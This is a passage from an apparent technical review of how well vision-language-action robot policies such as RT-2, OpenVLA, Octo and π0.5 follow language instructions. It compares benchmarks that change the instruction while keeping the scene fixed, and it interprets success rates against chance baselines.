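Web training made no difference to performance on practised tasks but greatly improved performance on everything else. A 5-billion-parameter version trained from scratch, without web data, averaged 9% across the new objects, backgrounds and surroundings, while the same network averaged 42% when it started from the VLM. The 12-billion-parameter version's scores need a caveat because PaLM-E's original training data included images from robots that can resemble the test scenes, though it didn't include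 any movements.

All 21 "hard" new-object requests consist of "pick" and a noun, such as "pick octopus toy" or "pick egg separator", so the movement is familiar and only the object is new. A robot can succeed by recognizing the named object, but if that object is the only one within reach, it can also succeed by picking up whatever is there.

The symbol tests are more convincing. In one group, Brohan and colleagues told the robot to move a Coke can near an X, a 3 or a Y, five times each, and the larger model succeeded in 14 of 15 trials. No demonstration had shown where a "3" belongs, so the policy couldn't recall a place for it. If all three symbols were on the table, as seems likely, a robot that picked one at random would succeed in about five of the 15 trials. The instruction seems to have worked as a separable goal here, at least for choosing a destination.

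The better-known test with celebrities provides weaker evidence. The models were asked to move the can to Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise or Snoop Dogg, again five times each. The larger model succeeded in 8 of 15 trials and the smaller one in 5. If all three photographs were on the table, choosing at random would produce five successes on average, and eight or more about 9% of the time. The OpenVLA paper later repeated the Taylor Swift request with three celebrity photographs on the table. RT-2-X, a version of RT-2 trained on data from many laboratories, succeeded in three of five trials and OpenVLA in two. These models may well recognize Taylor Swift, but there were too few trials to show it.

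Other requests were new in several ways at once. "Move banana near the sum of two plus one" requires both doing arithmetic and finding a 3, and the models succeeded on such requests in 25% and 35% of trials. One group combined Spanish, German and French commands with requests to match colours, so RT-2 has no separate score for new phrasing.

Brohan and colleagues also briefly trained a version of RT-2 to write a plan before each movement. Given "Bring me a drink", it wrote "pick 7up can" and then moved, in effect converting an unfamiliar request into one it had been trained on. They show examples but no success rates.

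### New movements

RT-2 can apply the skills in its robot data to new objects and places, but Brohan and colleagues write that "the robot does not acquire any ability to perform new motions" from web training. RT-2 did poorly at wiping with a towel, using tools, folding, and grasping an object by a particular part such as the handle. They attribute this to too little variety of skills in the robot data. RT-1's developers had reported the same limit in December 2022.

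Web data may be unsuitable for learning movements. The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) points out that it contains no record of forces or of contact between objects. A network can learn from captions what a towel is, but not how hard to press it on a table.

RT-2's test list includes two verbs that aren't among its eight training skills. At an unfamiliar office desk, the researchers asked the robot to "push" objects left or right and to "point at" them. These make up 7 of the 31 requests listed for that setting, where the larger model succeeded 35% of the time. The published score combines them with requests such as "pick stapler", so it doesn't show whether the robot ever pointed at an object.

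*Octo* (2024) reports a clearer test. Octo is an open-source policy trained on 800,000 demonstrations from many kinds of robot. A small version had to flip a cup on its side and put a block in a slot, neither of which it had seen this robot arm do. It succeeded in 10% and 0% of trials respectively, compared with 85% on practised tasks.

Such failures reveal little about whether the robot followed the instruction. In one RT-2 experiment, a robot that pushes objects around a table had the right goal but lacked the skill to achieve it. The arm went to the correct object first, but the object was a pen and rolled off the table.

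Some tasks fall between a practised movement and a new one. Google's robot data includes demonstrations of moving an apple near a plate but none of placing it on the plate. In tests by OpenVLA's developers, OpenVLA and RT-2-X each placed the apple on the plate in four of five trials. Training had covered putting other objects into containers, so the task probably required recombining learned skills more than producing a new one.

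### Words and goal images

Octo accepts either a sentence or a goal image, a photograph of how the scene should look at the end, so it also allows a comparison between the two that the Google models don't. During training, its developers randomly removed one or the other. When a demonstration had no language label, they always used the image.

On the WidowX, a small robot arm, Octo's success rate was 25% higher with goal images than with language. The perception and motor skills are the same in both cases, so some of the failures with language must come from how the policy is given the task. The developers suggest that goal images did better because they provide more information about how to do the task, and because only 56% of the training data had language labels. They also tried larger language encoders and further training of the existing one, but neither improved performance. They suspect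 the labels were too uniform for a better encoder to help.

This comparison doesn't establish that Octo neglected its instructions. Even a policy that follows language well might do better with a goal image, because the image shows exactly where the carrot should end up, and a policy given only a sentence has to work that out.

The small version of Octo succeeded in 80% of trials with new objects, only slightly below its score on practised tasks. The two new-object tasks were putting bread on a plate and putting a spoon on a glove. The developers specified both with goal images, so the result is evidence that Octo can handle unfamiliar objects, but not that it understands unfamiliar nouns.

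### When only one object makes sense

Many tests of new nouns don't measure whether the policy understands the noun. If a toy octopus is the only object on the table, a policy that ignores the instruction and picks up whatever is in front of it will always pass "pick octopus toy".

We can put a number on this. Suppose a table has k objects that the robot could sensibly pick up, and the testers request each equally often. A policy that always chooses correctly and grasps perfectly succeeds every time. One that grasps perfectly but ignores the words succeeds in 1/k of trials on average. Each success therefore favours instruction following by a factor of

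P(success | follows the words) / P(success | ignores the words) = 1 / (1/k) = k

With one object in the scene, the likelihood ratio is 1, so a success is no evidence that the policy follows instructions, even if the noun is unfamiliar. With two objects, five successes in a row favour instruction following over random choice by 2⁵ = 32 to 1. This assumes that a policy ignoring the instruction would pick each object equally often. If it might prefer one, testers can keep the layout fixed and request each object in turn, so that a policy that always picks the same object succeeds only half the time.

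The extra objects also have to be plausible targets. A tap and a draining board add clutter to a scene, but a robot that has only picked up food and cups is unlikely to try to pick up the tap.

Tests with only one object in the scene can miss differences in how well policies follow instructions. To choose a VLM to build on, OpenVLA compared policies trained from IDEFICS-1 and LLaVA. The two policies performed about equally well with one object in the scene. When there were several objects and the robot had to pick the one named, the LLaVA policy's success rate was 35 percentage points higher, averaged over five tasks.

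The same thing happened when they trained policies for a new robot arm. They compared OpenVLA with Octo and with Diffusion Policy, an imitation-learning method that they trained from scratch on the new tasks alone. The averages below are for familiar conditions, with three tasks in each column:

| Policy | Tasks with one instruction | Tasks with three possible objects |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 97% | 25% |
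| OpenVLA | 73% | 67% |
| Octo | 27% | 72% |

Diffusion Policy moved very well, but its 25% is no better than the third that a skilled policy would score by ignoring the instructions. Octo was often clumsy on the single-instruction tasks but scored highest on the multi-object tasks. Ranking these policies by their single-instruction results would have nearly reversed their order for instruction following. Each average covers only 30 to 36 trials, and the multi-object tasks gave half credit for touching the right object first, but the differences are large.

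The best test of instruction following among these early trials changed only the instruction. OpenVLA's developers placed two objects in a toy sink scene with a WidowX arm and asked for one of them, then restored exactly the same layout and asked for the other. They used three pairs of objects (an eggplant and a red bottle, cheese and a chili pepper, and a blue and a pink cup) and ran 30 trials per policy. A robot that moved towards the right object but didn't finish the task earned half a point.

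A policy that ignored the instruction could average at most 50% here. OpenVLA scored 90% and RT-2-X 85%, so both were clearly using the instruction. Octo scored 40% and RT-1-X, the multi-laboratory version of RT-1, scored 30%. These two might have ignored the instruction or only handled objects poorly, although the developers observed that they often went for the wrong object.

One of these pairs contained a counterfactual instruction. The training data from this sink included putting the eggplant into the pot, but none of the seven tasks recorded there involved the red bottle. OpenVLA scored 7.5 of 10 points on this pair. The eggplant instruction can account for at most 5, so the policy scored at least 2.5 of 5 on the bottle instruction. It therefore departed from the practised task at least some of the time when instructed to do something else.

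In every training demonstration from the sink, the gripper started directly above the target object, so a policy could find the target by moving straight down. This shortcut was unavailable in the paired trials, where the gripper always started from the same neutral position. Octo put the eggplant in the pot in five of ten trials when the gripper started above it, but in only one of ten when it didn't. Octo may have relied on the shortcut, but the difficulty of reaching sideways might explain the drop just as well. OpenVLA succeeded in all ten trials from each starting position.

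These results are much better than those of Fang and colleagues, who found that leading VLAs neglected instructions. One possible reason is that OpenVLA was tested at the sink directly after training on demonstrations from many laboratories, without fine-tuning. A policy fine-tuned on one task per scene has far less need to keep using the noun in its instructions.

OpenVLA was also much better at choosing between objects than at handling new requests. It earned 14.5 of 40 points on four tasks with unseen targets or instructions, such as moving a toy skull or lifting a roll of white tape. Most policies failed on the tape because they pushed the gripper into the hole in the middle, which is a problem with grasping, not with understanding the word "tape". RT-2-X earned 15.5 points on the same tasks. That one-point lead is too small to need an explanation, though OpenVLA's developers attributed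 it to the web data kept in RT-2-X's training.

Taken together, the developers covered new nouns fairly well and new phrasing hardly at all:

| Policy | New noun | New phrasing | New pairing or relation | New movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 23% for picking, without simulated practice | Not tested | 76% | Not tested |
| RT-2 | 62–84% | No separate score | No separate score | A few verbs, no separate score |
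| Octo (small) | 80%, but from goal images | Not tested | No separate score | 5% |
| OpenVLA | Toy skull 5 of 10, white tape 1 of 10 | Not tested | Apple on plate 4 of 5 | Not tested |

OpenVLA's developers do report a category called "motion generalization", but it refers to familiar movements towards objects in new positions.

### Trials outside the developers' own laboratories

Success rates on real robots depend heavily on who sets up the test. Octo's developers reported that its small version put the eggplant in the pot in 90% of trials and the carrot on the plate in 80%. When OpenVLA's developers tested the larger version, it succeeded in one trial in ten with the eggplant and none in ten with the carrot. They had made the pot out of paper because they couldn't buy the original, used a longer carrot and started the gripper further away. They also said they had designed harder tests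 than earlier work. Results vary even within the Octo project, whose web page gives an average of only 50% for language tasks on the WidowX.

One developer's 80% success rate can't be compared with another's 50% unless both policies faced the same objects in the same positions. The more careful studies, including RT-2 and OpenVLA, run the policies one after another in identical layouts. That makes the comparison fair, but the tasks are still chosen by a team with an interest in promoting its own model.

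In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025) had many people make that choice. Evaluators at seven academic institutions compared seven general-purpose policies in pairs, in more than 600 trials on real robots. They all used DROID, a standard robot-arm setup, but had no fixed list of tasks, rooms or objects. The researchers found that this method ranked the policies more accurately than conventional testing at a single site. The evaluation isn't fully independent of the developers, since Pertsch also worked on OpenVLA.

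RoboArena doesn't fix its tasks in advance, so developers can't tune a policy to them, and a policy that has only memorized a few scenes should do badly in a laboratory it hasn't seen. But RoboArena's rankings don't separate instruction following from grasping and speed. A policy can win a comparison because it drops fewer objects, even if both policies reached for the same wrong one.

### How much web knowledge survives

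The success of RT-2 suggested that a VLA keeps what its VLM learned from the web, but by 2026 this looked less certain. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* says there is only thin evidence that web knowledge survives training on robot actions. It cites research on the ChatVLA model that found that training on actions can leave a model unable to describe the scene in which it is moving objects.

Asking a VLA questions in text doesn't settle the matter, because a model may be able to name Taylor Swift without using the name to guide the arm, or may still recognize her but have lost the ability to produce sentences. A failed robot trial doesn't settle it either, because the robot may have identified the right answer but dropped the can.

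To get around both problems, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, had VLAs answer questions by moving a cube in simulation. In each trial, two pictures lie at known positions on a table, and the robot has to put the cube on the one that answers the question. For example, a question about emotions might ask the robot to put the cube on the happier of two faces. The movement is short and always much the same, so motor skill matters less than in most robot tests.

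They converted 1,720 questions from existing VLM benchmarks, in 12 categories that range from colours and shapes to traffic signs and celebrities. Each question appears twice, with the left and right pictures swapped. A policy that always goes left therefore scores exactly 50%, and so does one that guesses. This design avoids the single-object problem, since both pictures are equally reasonable places for a cube.

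The scoring still leaves some ambiguity. A trial succeeds if the cube ends up close enough to the centre of the right picture, so a robot that often misses both pictures can score well below 50% regardless of what it knows. Kachaev and colleagues therefore treat scores below chance as a failure to understand the setup or a systematic preference for the wrong answer, and scores near chance as a lack of usable knowledge. They acknowledge that the test reduces the influence of motor skill but doesn't remove it.

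Seven VLAs performed solidly on simple concepts but fell further behind the VLMs they were built from on richer categories. This roughly matches the physical trials, where RT-2 did better with symbols such as an X or a 3 than with celebrities. Success with "the red cup" is therefore a poor guide to whether a robot will understand a request that depends on knowledge of the world.

The networks still contained some of the knowledge that the robots failed to act on. Kachaev and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from the activity in each layer. The classifiers worked best on the middle layers and less well on the upper ones, and they could sometimes identify the right picture even when the robot chose the wrong one.

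VLAs whose developers had mixed questions about images into their robot training tended to retain more. But these few models also differ in size, data and design, so the correlation can't show that the mixing was responsible. RT-2's developers had tested the idea more directly by training otherwise identical models with and without web data. For the 55-billion-parameter version, keeping the web data raised average success in new conditions from 52% to 63%. For the 5-billion-parameter version, it raised the average only from 42% to 44%, although success with easy new objects rose from 24% to 60%.

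According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, the clearest controlled evidence comes from later work on action experts, the type of component that π0 uses to generate movement. Training a new action expert together with the VLM damaged the VLM. Shielding the VLM from the action expert's training signal, while continuing to train it on images and text, made training faster and improved generalization. Xu and colleagues found no such benefit from shielding alone, which lowered success with unseen containers in their experiment. The benefit may therefore come from the continued training on images and text.

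## Simulated tests that keep the scene and change the instruction

OpenVLA's small test at the toy sink changed only the requested object. In a simulator, researchers can restore a scene exactly, thousands of times, and change only the instruction. These tests use scenes the policy saw in training, so an unfamiliar image can't explain a failure. If the requested task is feasible and the robot still performs the one it was trained to do in that scene, the policy is most likely choosing the task from the scene and ignoring the instruction.

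*RoboInF* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scene and the robot's starting position have to stay fixed when the instruction changes, because otherwise a difference in behaviour may come from harder perception or a harder task. The benchmark keeps a scene only if a scripted expert can carry out all of its six to twelve instructions from the same starting state, and 566 of 1,006 candidate scenes passed. It also checks how the robot did the task, because pressing two buttons in the wrong order can leave the same final state as the right order. The benchmarks below are mostly less strict on both points.

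### LIBERO-CF

In February 2026, Fang and colleagues released LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 counterfactual tasks in LIBERO's scene layouts. It has four suites:

- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) requests objects that were only background in the original task.
- CF-Object (10 tasks) requests a different object from the trained one.
- CF-Long (10 tasks) consists of longer tasks with new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) requests objects that the policy never saw during fine-tuning, so here the picture isn't entirely familiar.

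They ran each task 50 times per policy and scored every trial twice. The "faithful" scores compare the robot's behaviour with the requested task, and the "biased" scores compare it with the task trained in that scene. Each comparison includes a grounding rate and a success rate. Fang and colleagues used the developers' LIBERO versions of OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, and fine-tuned the fourth policy, a 0.9-billion-parameter VLA called X-VLA, on LIBERO themselves.

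| Policy | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Touched old target | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

These are averages over the four suites. All four policies completed the old task far more often than the requested one. OpenVLA-OFT hardly ever did anything but the old task, which it completed 78.6% of the time.

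The averages hide large differences between suites. In CF-Spatial, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of trials and completed the requested task more often than the old one (34.4% against 19.1%). It did better there than its successor, π0.5. In CF-Object, π0 touched the requested object in 6.0% of trials and never completed the requested task. X-VLA completed the requested task in 47.6% of CF-Long trials and the old task in 9.1%, but it also never completed the requested task in CF-Object. None of these policies, except perhaps OpenVLA-OFT, is simply "language-blind".

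Some of the touches may have been accidental. In CF-Long, π0.5 touched the requested object in 51.6% of trials and the old target in 58.4%, so it touched both in at least 10% of trials.

Fang and colleagues also mapped where π0.5 closed its gripper over 50 trials on CF-Spatial tasks. With the training instruction, the grasps formed a tight cluster around the training object. With a counterfactual instruction, they spread over both the requested object and the training object. The change in instruction moved some of the grasps, which wouldn't happen if the policy relied only on the scene, but many stayed at the training object.

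### Taking the familiar object away

If the familiar object attracts the gripper, removing it should help. Fang and colleagues took the training-task object out of the CF-Spatial scenes and gave the same counterfactual instructions:

| Policy | Grounding, before → after removal | Success, before → after removal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% → 31.9% | 1.1% → 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% → 92.7% | 34.4% → 51.1% |
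| π0.5 | 39.3% → 68.5% | 24.4% → 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% → 64.4% | 20.0% → 40.0% |

Average success doubled without any extra training. The policies must have had more skill at the requested tasks than their original scores suggested, and the familiar object must have kept them from using it.

The test is weaker evidence that the policy follows the instruction once the familiar object is gone. As in the robot trials with few objects on the table, a policy that ignores the words will also do better with one fewer object to choose from. To rule this out, the testers would need to leave at least two objects the policy hasn't practised with on the table and request each in turn.

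### New tasks in LIBERO's scenes

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, produced even lower scores. It changes LIBERO in several ways, including moving the objects and rewording the instructions. Its Task perturbation changes the target object or the action but builds the new task from parts that occur in training. The paper's formal definition keeps the scene the same, but elsewhere the paper describes the variants as having new sets of objects, so some may change more than the instruction.

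Each task had 50 trials. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) lists average success rates across the four suites of 0.0% for OpenVLA and π0 and 0.8% for π0.5, although all three succeeded in more than 92% of trials on the original tasks. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) lists OpenVLA-OFT at 0.63%. Newer policies do somewhat better, with SimVLA at 6.0% and QuoVLA, the best listed model, at 25.5%. QuoVLA's score also shows that at least a good part of the new tasks can be done.

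The zeros on LIBERO-Goal are the most informative. LIBERO-PRO's *LIBERO PRO Webpage* reports a success rate of 0.00 there for OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. These policies succeeded in at least 92% of trials on the original suite, where a policy can't do well if it ignores its instruction. So they do use their instructions, but only to choose among the ten tasks they were trained on.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies rely on rote memorization. In one test, they removed the requested salad dressing from the scene, and the gripper still reached for its usual place. OpenVLA-OFT may have done something similar in the removal test, where it touched the requested object in less than a third of trials even without the competitor. However, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor benchmark, cautions that such failures don't by themselves show that memorization is the cause. The Task scores record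 only success, so they can't distinguish clumsiness from a wrong choice.

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) tried to find out which part of the instruction goes unused. They wrote 59 new tasks for unchanged scenes from three LIBERO suites, each changing one of four things, and checked in the simulator that the robot could grasp each object and reach each destination. They then ran 20 trials of π0.5 on each new task and each of the 40 original ones. It succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

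| What changed | Example | Tasks | π0.5's successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The ramekin instead of the bowl | 38 | 223 of 760 (29%) |
| Destination | Onto the stove instead of the plate | 13 | 0 of 260 (0%) |
| Spatial description | The bowl beside the plate instead of the one beside the ramekin | 5 | 11 of 100 (11%) |
| Action | Open a drawer instead of moving the bowl | 3 | 19 of 60 (32%) |

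The training data may explain the result for destinations. Twelve of the 13 tasks use scenes from LIBERO-Spatial, where every practised task ends with the bowl on the plate, so the policy had no reason to learn to use the words for the destination. Hou and Zhao conclude that the model almost completely ignores descriptions of the target location. This is probably right for these scenes, but only the remaining task, from LIBERO-Goal, uses a scene where the practised destinations varied. Its result of 0 out of 20 is too little evidence for a claim about destinations in general.

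Results also vary within the other rows. When the new instruction named a ramekin or a box of cookies instead of the bowl, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 160 trials. With new target objects in LIBERO-Object's scenes, it succeeded in 166 of 440. Of the 11 successes on the five tasks with a new spatial description, nine came from one task. Hou and Zhao suspect that π0.5 succeeds when a new instruction happens to match a pattern from training.

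They also tested π0, SmolVLA and π0-FAST (a version of π0 that produces its movements as tokens), which succeeded in 3–9% of trials on the new tasks. But in these tests the policies also completed fewer than half of the original tasks, whereas Fang and colleagues measured a 94.2% success rate for π0 on the same four suites. The policies' failures on the new tasks are therefore hard to interpret.

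π0.5 succeeded in 38% of Hou and Zhao's trials with new objects in LIBERO-Object but in only 5.8% of the trials in CF-Object, although the two tests look much the same. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. It reassigned the target in LIBERO-Object's scenes and tested two policies fine-tuned on LIBERO. The policies went to the requested object in 99–100% of runs when it stood at one of the two positions where training targets had stood. When it stood anywhere else, one policy went to it in 49 of 400 runs and the other in none. A benchmark's average could therefore depend mostly on where its target objects stand.

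### Training with many tasks in each scene

LIBERO-CF, LIBERO-PRO and LangGap all test policies whose training scenes mostly revealed which task to do. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also changes the training data. Its simulated benchmark has 75 training tasks in six scene configurations, four of which support 16 tasks each. The uncertainty about the instruction once the scene is known, H(l | o), is 3.78 bits in RoboFollow and 0.88 bits in LIBERO, with paraphrases counted as one instruction. LIBERO-Goal accounts for 0.83 of LIBERO's 0.88 bits, because it contains a quarter of the tasks and has an uncertainty of 3.3 bits.

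The tasks cover spatial relations, properties such as colour and size, constraints on the route or final orientation, and simple logic ("first A, then B", "not A", "if A then B, else C"). After fine-tuning on 3,750 demonstrations, each policy is tested at four levels. L0 repeats the training conditions. L1 swaps object positions but keeps the instruction. L2, the relevant level here, keeps the layout but recombines familiar words into a new instruction. L3 changes both.

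RoboFollow also separates choice from clumsiness better than a plain success rate does. At each stage of a task, an Intent Score records whether the policy went for the right object, relation, waypoint or branch, and an Execution Score records whether it completed that stage. For π0.5 the scores were:

| Type of task | Intent, L0 | Intent, L2 | Execution, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 99.1% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
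| Properties and actions | 100.0% | 32.4% | 24.6% |
| Route and orientation | 85.0% | 30.0% | 29.8% |
| Logic | 84.1% | 33.6% | 30.4% |
| Average | 92.1% | 38.5% | 35.7% |

The policy loses more than 50 points by choosing wrongly and only about three more by failing to carry out its choice. None of the nine policies averaged above 40% for intent at L2. These scores may overstate the policies' ability, because a robot earns credit for each correct stage. On the route and orientation tasks, π0.5 scored 30% for intent at L2 but completed none of the tasks.

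With an empty instruction, π0.5's average intent score in the training conditions was only 15%, so it relied heavily on the words, and these failures can't come from choosing movements from the scene alone. Guo and colleagues describe the policies as treating instructions like shallow task identifiers, which fits the results well. Even with 16 tasks in a scene, a policy can succeed by memorizing 16 sentences and the movement that goes with each, without learning what "small", "red" and "push" each contribute.

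They also tried more data on the tasks about properties and actions. Increasing the demonstrations per task from 25 to 50 raised π0.5's L2 intent score from 33.5% to 37.8%. The score was about 32% with either one or five wordings per instruction, and 37.8% with three.

### How much of the failure is clumsiness

Unlike RoboFollow, LIBERO-CF doesn't restrict its tests to actions that the policies have practised, and its low success rates partly reflect poor handling of objects. By a rough estimate from the averages, π0.5 completed the old task about 93% of the time after touching the old target (60.9 / 65.6), but completed the requested task about 43% of the time after touching the requested object (13.2 / 30.8). The equivalent figures for OpenVLA-OFT are 94% and 9%.

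If π0.5 had touched the requested objects no more often but handled them as well as the old ones, its success rate would have risen from 13% to about 29%. If it had touched the requested object in every trial but handled it no better, the rate would have been about 43%. Both problems lowered success, but choosing the wrong object lowered it more. Accidental touches make the handling look worse than it was, so poor handling probably accounts for less of the failure than these figures suggest. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in fewer than one trial in 20, so there is little to estimate for it.

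In LangGap, Hou and Zhao fine-tuned π0.5 on 56 demonstrations of a single new task, and its success on that task rose from 3.75% to 90%. So the movement was well within what the model could learn, but it may not have had the skill before fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues controlled for skill more directly. They built their benchmark's scenes from the objects and tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. They tested 12 policies trained on RoboTwin's demonstrations but excluded two from their conclusions, one because it receives task names instead of instructions and one because it could hardly do the training tasks. Ten of the training tasks were related to the new scenes, and nine of the remaining ten policies could complete at least nine of these tasks in 70% or more of trials on each.

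They then replayed identical starting states and asked for each candidate object in turn. The ten policies followed every instruction on 39 of 1,000 starting states, or 3.9%. Choosing objects at random would achieve 16%. The policies did worse than chance because they moved the same object first on 68% of the states, regardless of the instruction. This also makes ordinary success rates on such scenes misleading. The policies succeeded in 77.0% of trials in a scene where they were asked for the smaller block, which they preferred anyway, and in 1.2% where they were asked for the block on the plate.

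Li and colleagues also tested one of these policies, DM0.5, with a separate vision-language agent that selected the target and left the movement to DM0.5. They used three scenes with ten starting states each. On its own, DM0.5 had failed at least one instruction from every starting state. With the agent, it obeyed every instruction from seven, six and three of the ten states in the respective scenes. Much of DM0.5's difficulty was evidently in selecting the target, though the lowest score suggests that movement may also have been a problem.

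### Narrow fine-tuning or VLAs in general

All these policies had trained on the benchmark's own scenes or closely related ones, usually with few tasks in each, so their scores should not be generalized to every VLA. OpenVLA, tested at the sink without fine-tuning, scored 90% when only the instruction changed.

ManipScope provides the clearest evidence that the training data matter. Each RoboTwin block task behind its scenes has one fixed goal, and the instructions for that task differ only in wording, so a policy never has to use them to choose among blocks. Li and colleagues asked for the blue block in two of the unmodified training tasks, and five of six policies never moved it first in 100 runs combined. When asked for the largest block in a task about size, eight policies moved it first in one of 160 runs combined. In each case, the policies preferred the block that the scripted demonstrations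 handled first. The researchers predicted this before collecting the size data, which makes the explanation more convincing, but they didn't retrain any policy to test it.

Narrow data didn't make the failure inevitable, though. In a scene with three colours, LingBot-VA followed every instruction from all ten starting states and π0.5 from six, after training on the same demonstrations, according to their developers. Both had earlier been trained on other robot data, but so had DM0.5 and several other policies that followed every instruction from only 0–2% of states across the ten scenes. Broad earlier training therefore isn't enough to prevent the failure. Something else about the model or its training must matter, but the policies differ in too many ways for ManipScope to identify it.

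An agent that uses the general-purpose model GPT-6 to control the robot through tool calls followed every instruction on 44 of 50 starting states. This rules out unclear wording and impossible tasks as the main causes of the policies' failures, but it doesn't show whether the policies disregarded the instruction or failed to work out which object it meant. Guo and colleagues found some support for the second explanation when the vision-language part of their fine-tuned π0.5 correctly answered three of twenty questions about the objects, colours and positions in a scene.

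RoboFollow is evidence that scenes with a single task aren't the only cause, since its policies practised many tasks per scene and still failed on new combinations. Its training set is narrow in a different way, with 75 tasks in a handful of scenes. None of these studies tests the same policy before and after fine-tuning, in the same scenes and with the same requests. If a policy followed new instructions before fine-tuning but not afterwards, that would show that the narrow data had damaged an existing ability. For now, narrow fine-tuning looks like the main reason policies repeat the old task, but a weak grasp of how words combine could well remain after broader training.

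## Tests that remove, negate or reword the instruction

Besides swapping one sensible request for another, researchers have deleted the instruction, replaced it with gibberish, added "do not", or changed one word to a synonym. The results seem contradictory, because π0.5 succeeds on about half of LIBERO with no instruction but fails almost every time when "hot plate" replaces "stove".

### Empty instructions

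Fang and colleagues ran three policies on LIBERO's ordinary tasks with and without the instruction text. Each arrow goes from the success rate (%) with the instruction to the rate without it.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 → 83.2 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 97.9 → 10.0 | 94.5 → 85.0 | 97.1 → 69.1 |
| π0.5 | 98.8 → 68.2 | 98.2 → 56.6 | 98.0 → 10.2 | 92.4 → 71.6 | 96.9 → 51.7 |
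| π0 | 96.8 → 28.0 | 98.8 → 26.8 | 95.8 → 3.4 | 85.2 → 15.6 | 94.2 → 18.5 |

On Goal, the success rates of all three models fell to about 10% or less. A skilled policy that picks a task at random would succeed about one time in ten, and OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 came very close to that rate. π0 did worse, which suggests that removing the text also impaired its movements.

Goal is the informative suite because it is the only one where a policy needs the instruction. On the other three, a high score without text shows that the scene was enough to pick the task, but a low score is hard to interpret. Without text, π0 fell to 26.8% on Object, yet the model that Lian and colleagues trained without any instructions reached 99.6%, so the images contain everything π0 needed. π0 may have come to depend on the instruction anyway, or the empty text input may have been so unlike its training data that it disrupted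 the whole network.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) ran the same kind of test on five VLAs, including Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 and SmolVLA, a small model with 450 million parameters. Dashes mark combinations without a reported result.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92 → 58 | 100 → 96 | 98 → 12 | – |
| π0.5 | 91.0 → 55.0 | 91.0 → 31.6 | 92.6 → 5.8 | 86.4 → 56.6 |
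| X-VLA | 98 → 48 | 100 → 60 | 94 → 10 | 88 → 28 |
| GR00T N1.5 | – | 93 → 70 | 97 → 0 | 83 → 67 |
| SmolVLA | – | 89.2 → 0.0 | – | – |

The two studies agree about Goal but not about the other suites, where the exact percentages are not very reliable. Without text, π0.5 scored 56.6% on Object in one study and 31.6% in the other. For π0.5 and SmolVLA, Grant and colleagues ran each task 50 times from a single fixed layout. Their 500 trials per suite cover only ten layouts, so one unlucky layout can change the score by ten points. A smaller batch of their trials gave 22% on Object. Their π0.5 also did worse than the other study's with normal instructions, so the model weights or the surrounding software may have differed too.

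SmolVLA's score of zero without an instruction probably isn't evidence that it understands language, although it looks like strong dependence on it. The policy succeeded in 0 of 12 trials with an empty string, and a single token or irrelevant text did no better, compared with 11 of 12 with the true instruction. A different version of SmolVLA, trained on the MetaWorld benchmark, scored 82% on the easy tasks without text and 85% with it. On the hard tasks, it scored 41% without text and 62% with it. How a policy reacts to missing text evidently depends on its training data as well as its design.

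Grant and colleagues also replaced the object's name with a wrong one. X-VLA still completed the original task in 60–90% of trials on Object, at least as often as with no instruction, but in only 4–10% on Goal.

A third study, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), instead reports that OpenVLA-OFT without text kept its success on Object and lost a significant amount only on Long. This is probably a mistake, and Fei and colleagues may have mixed up Long and Goal. Both other studies found the collapse on Goal, and Fang and colleagues measured a fairly small loss on Long.

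Even on Goal, where a policy needs the instruction, it can score almost perfectly by using the instruction only to tell the ten tasks apart, without understanding the words. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, with about 90 million parameters, that receives a task number instead of the instruction and uses it to look up a list of values learned in training. The network scored 98.8% on Goal, 99.0% on Spatial, 100% on Object and 92.4% on Long. These scores come from the best of several saved versions, chosen by their results on the test itself, but the final version still scored 94.8% on Goal.

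### Gibberish, missing objects and "do not"

Zhou and colleagues took the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket and replaced it with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and "xxx". The arm followed nearly the same path and reached for the salad dressing. When they restored the instruction but put alphabet soup in place of the dressing, the gripper took the soup. The arm also reached for the dressing's usual place when the dressing was gone.

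These are illustrations, without counts of how often each behavior occurred. The gibberish result also comes from a scene that reveals its task, so it adds little to the empty-instruction tests. Grasping the soup is more informative because the instruction was clear and the policy didn't check that the named object was there. However, either shortcut would produce this behavior, since both lead the policy to the place where the dressing used to stand.

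Grant and colleagues tested negation by telling π0.5 not to do a task. It still did the task in 29 of 30 trials (96.7%), compared with 26 (86.7%) under the normal instruction, a difference that could easily be chance. In ordinary demonstrations the robot always does something, so π0.5 had probably never seen a robot stay still because of a "do not". The result shows that π0.5 doesn't act on the meaning of the whole sentence, but it could have either ignored all the words or recognized the familiar ones and skipped the "do not".

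A fairer test would give the robot something else to do, as in "don't take the soup, take the butter". RoboFollow's logic tasks come closer to such a test because the training data includes rules such as "not A". π0.5 struggled with new combinations in these tasks.

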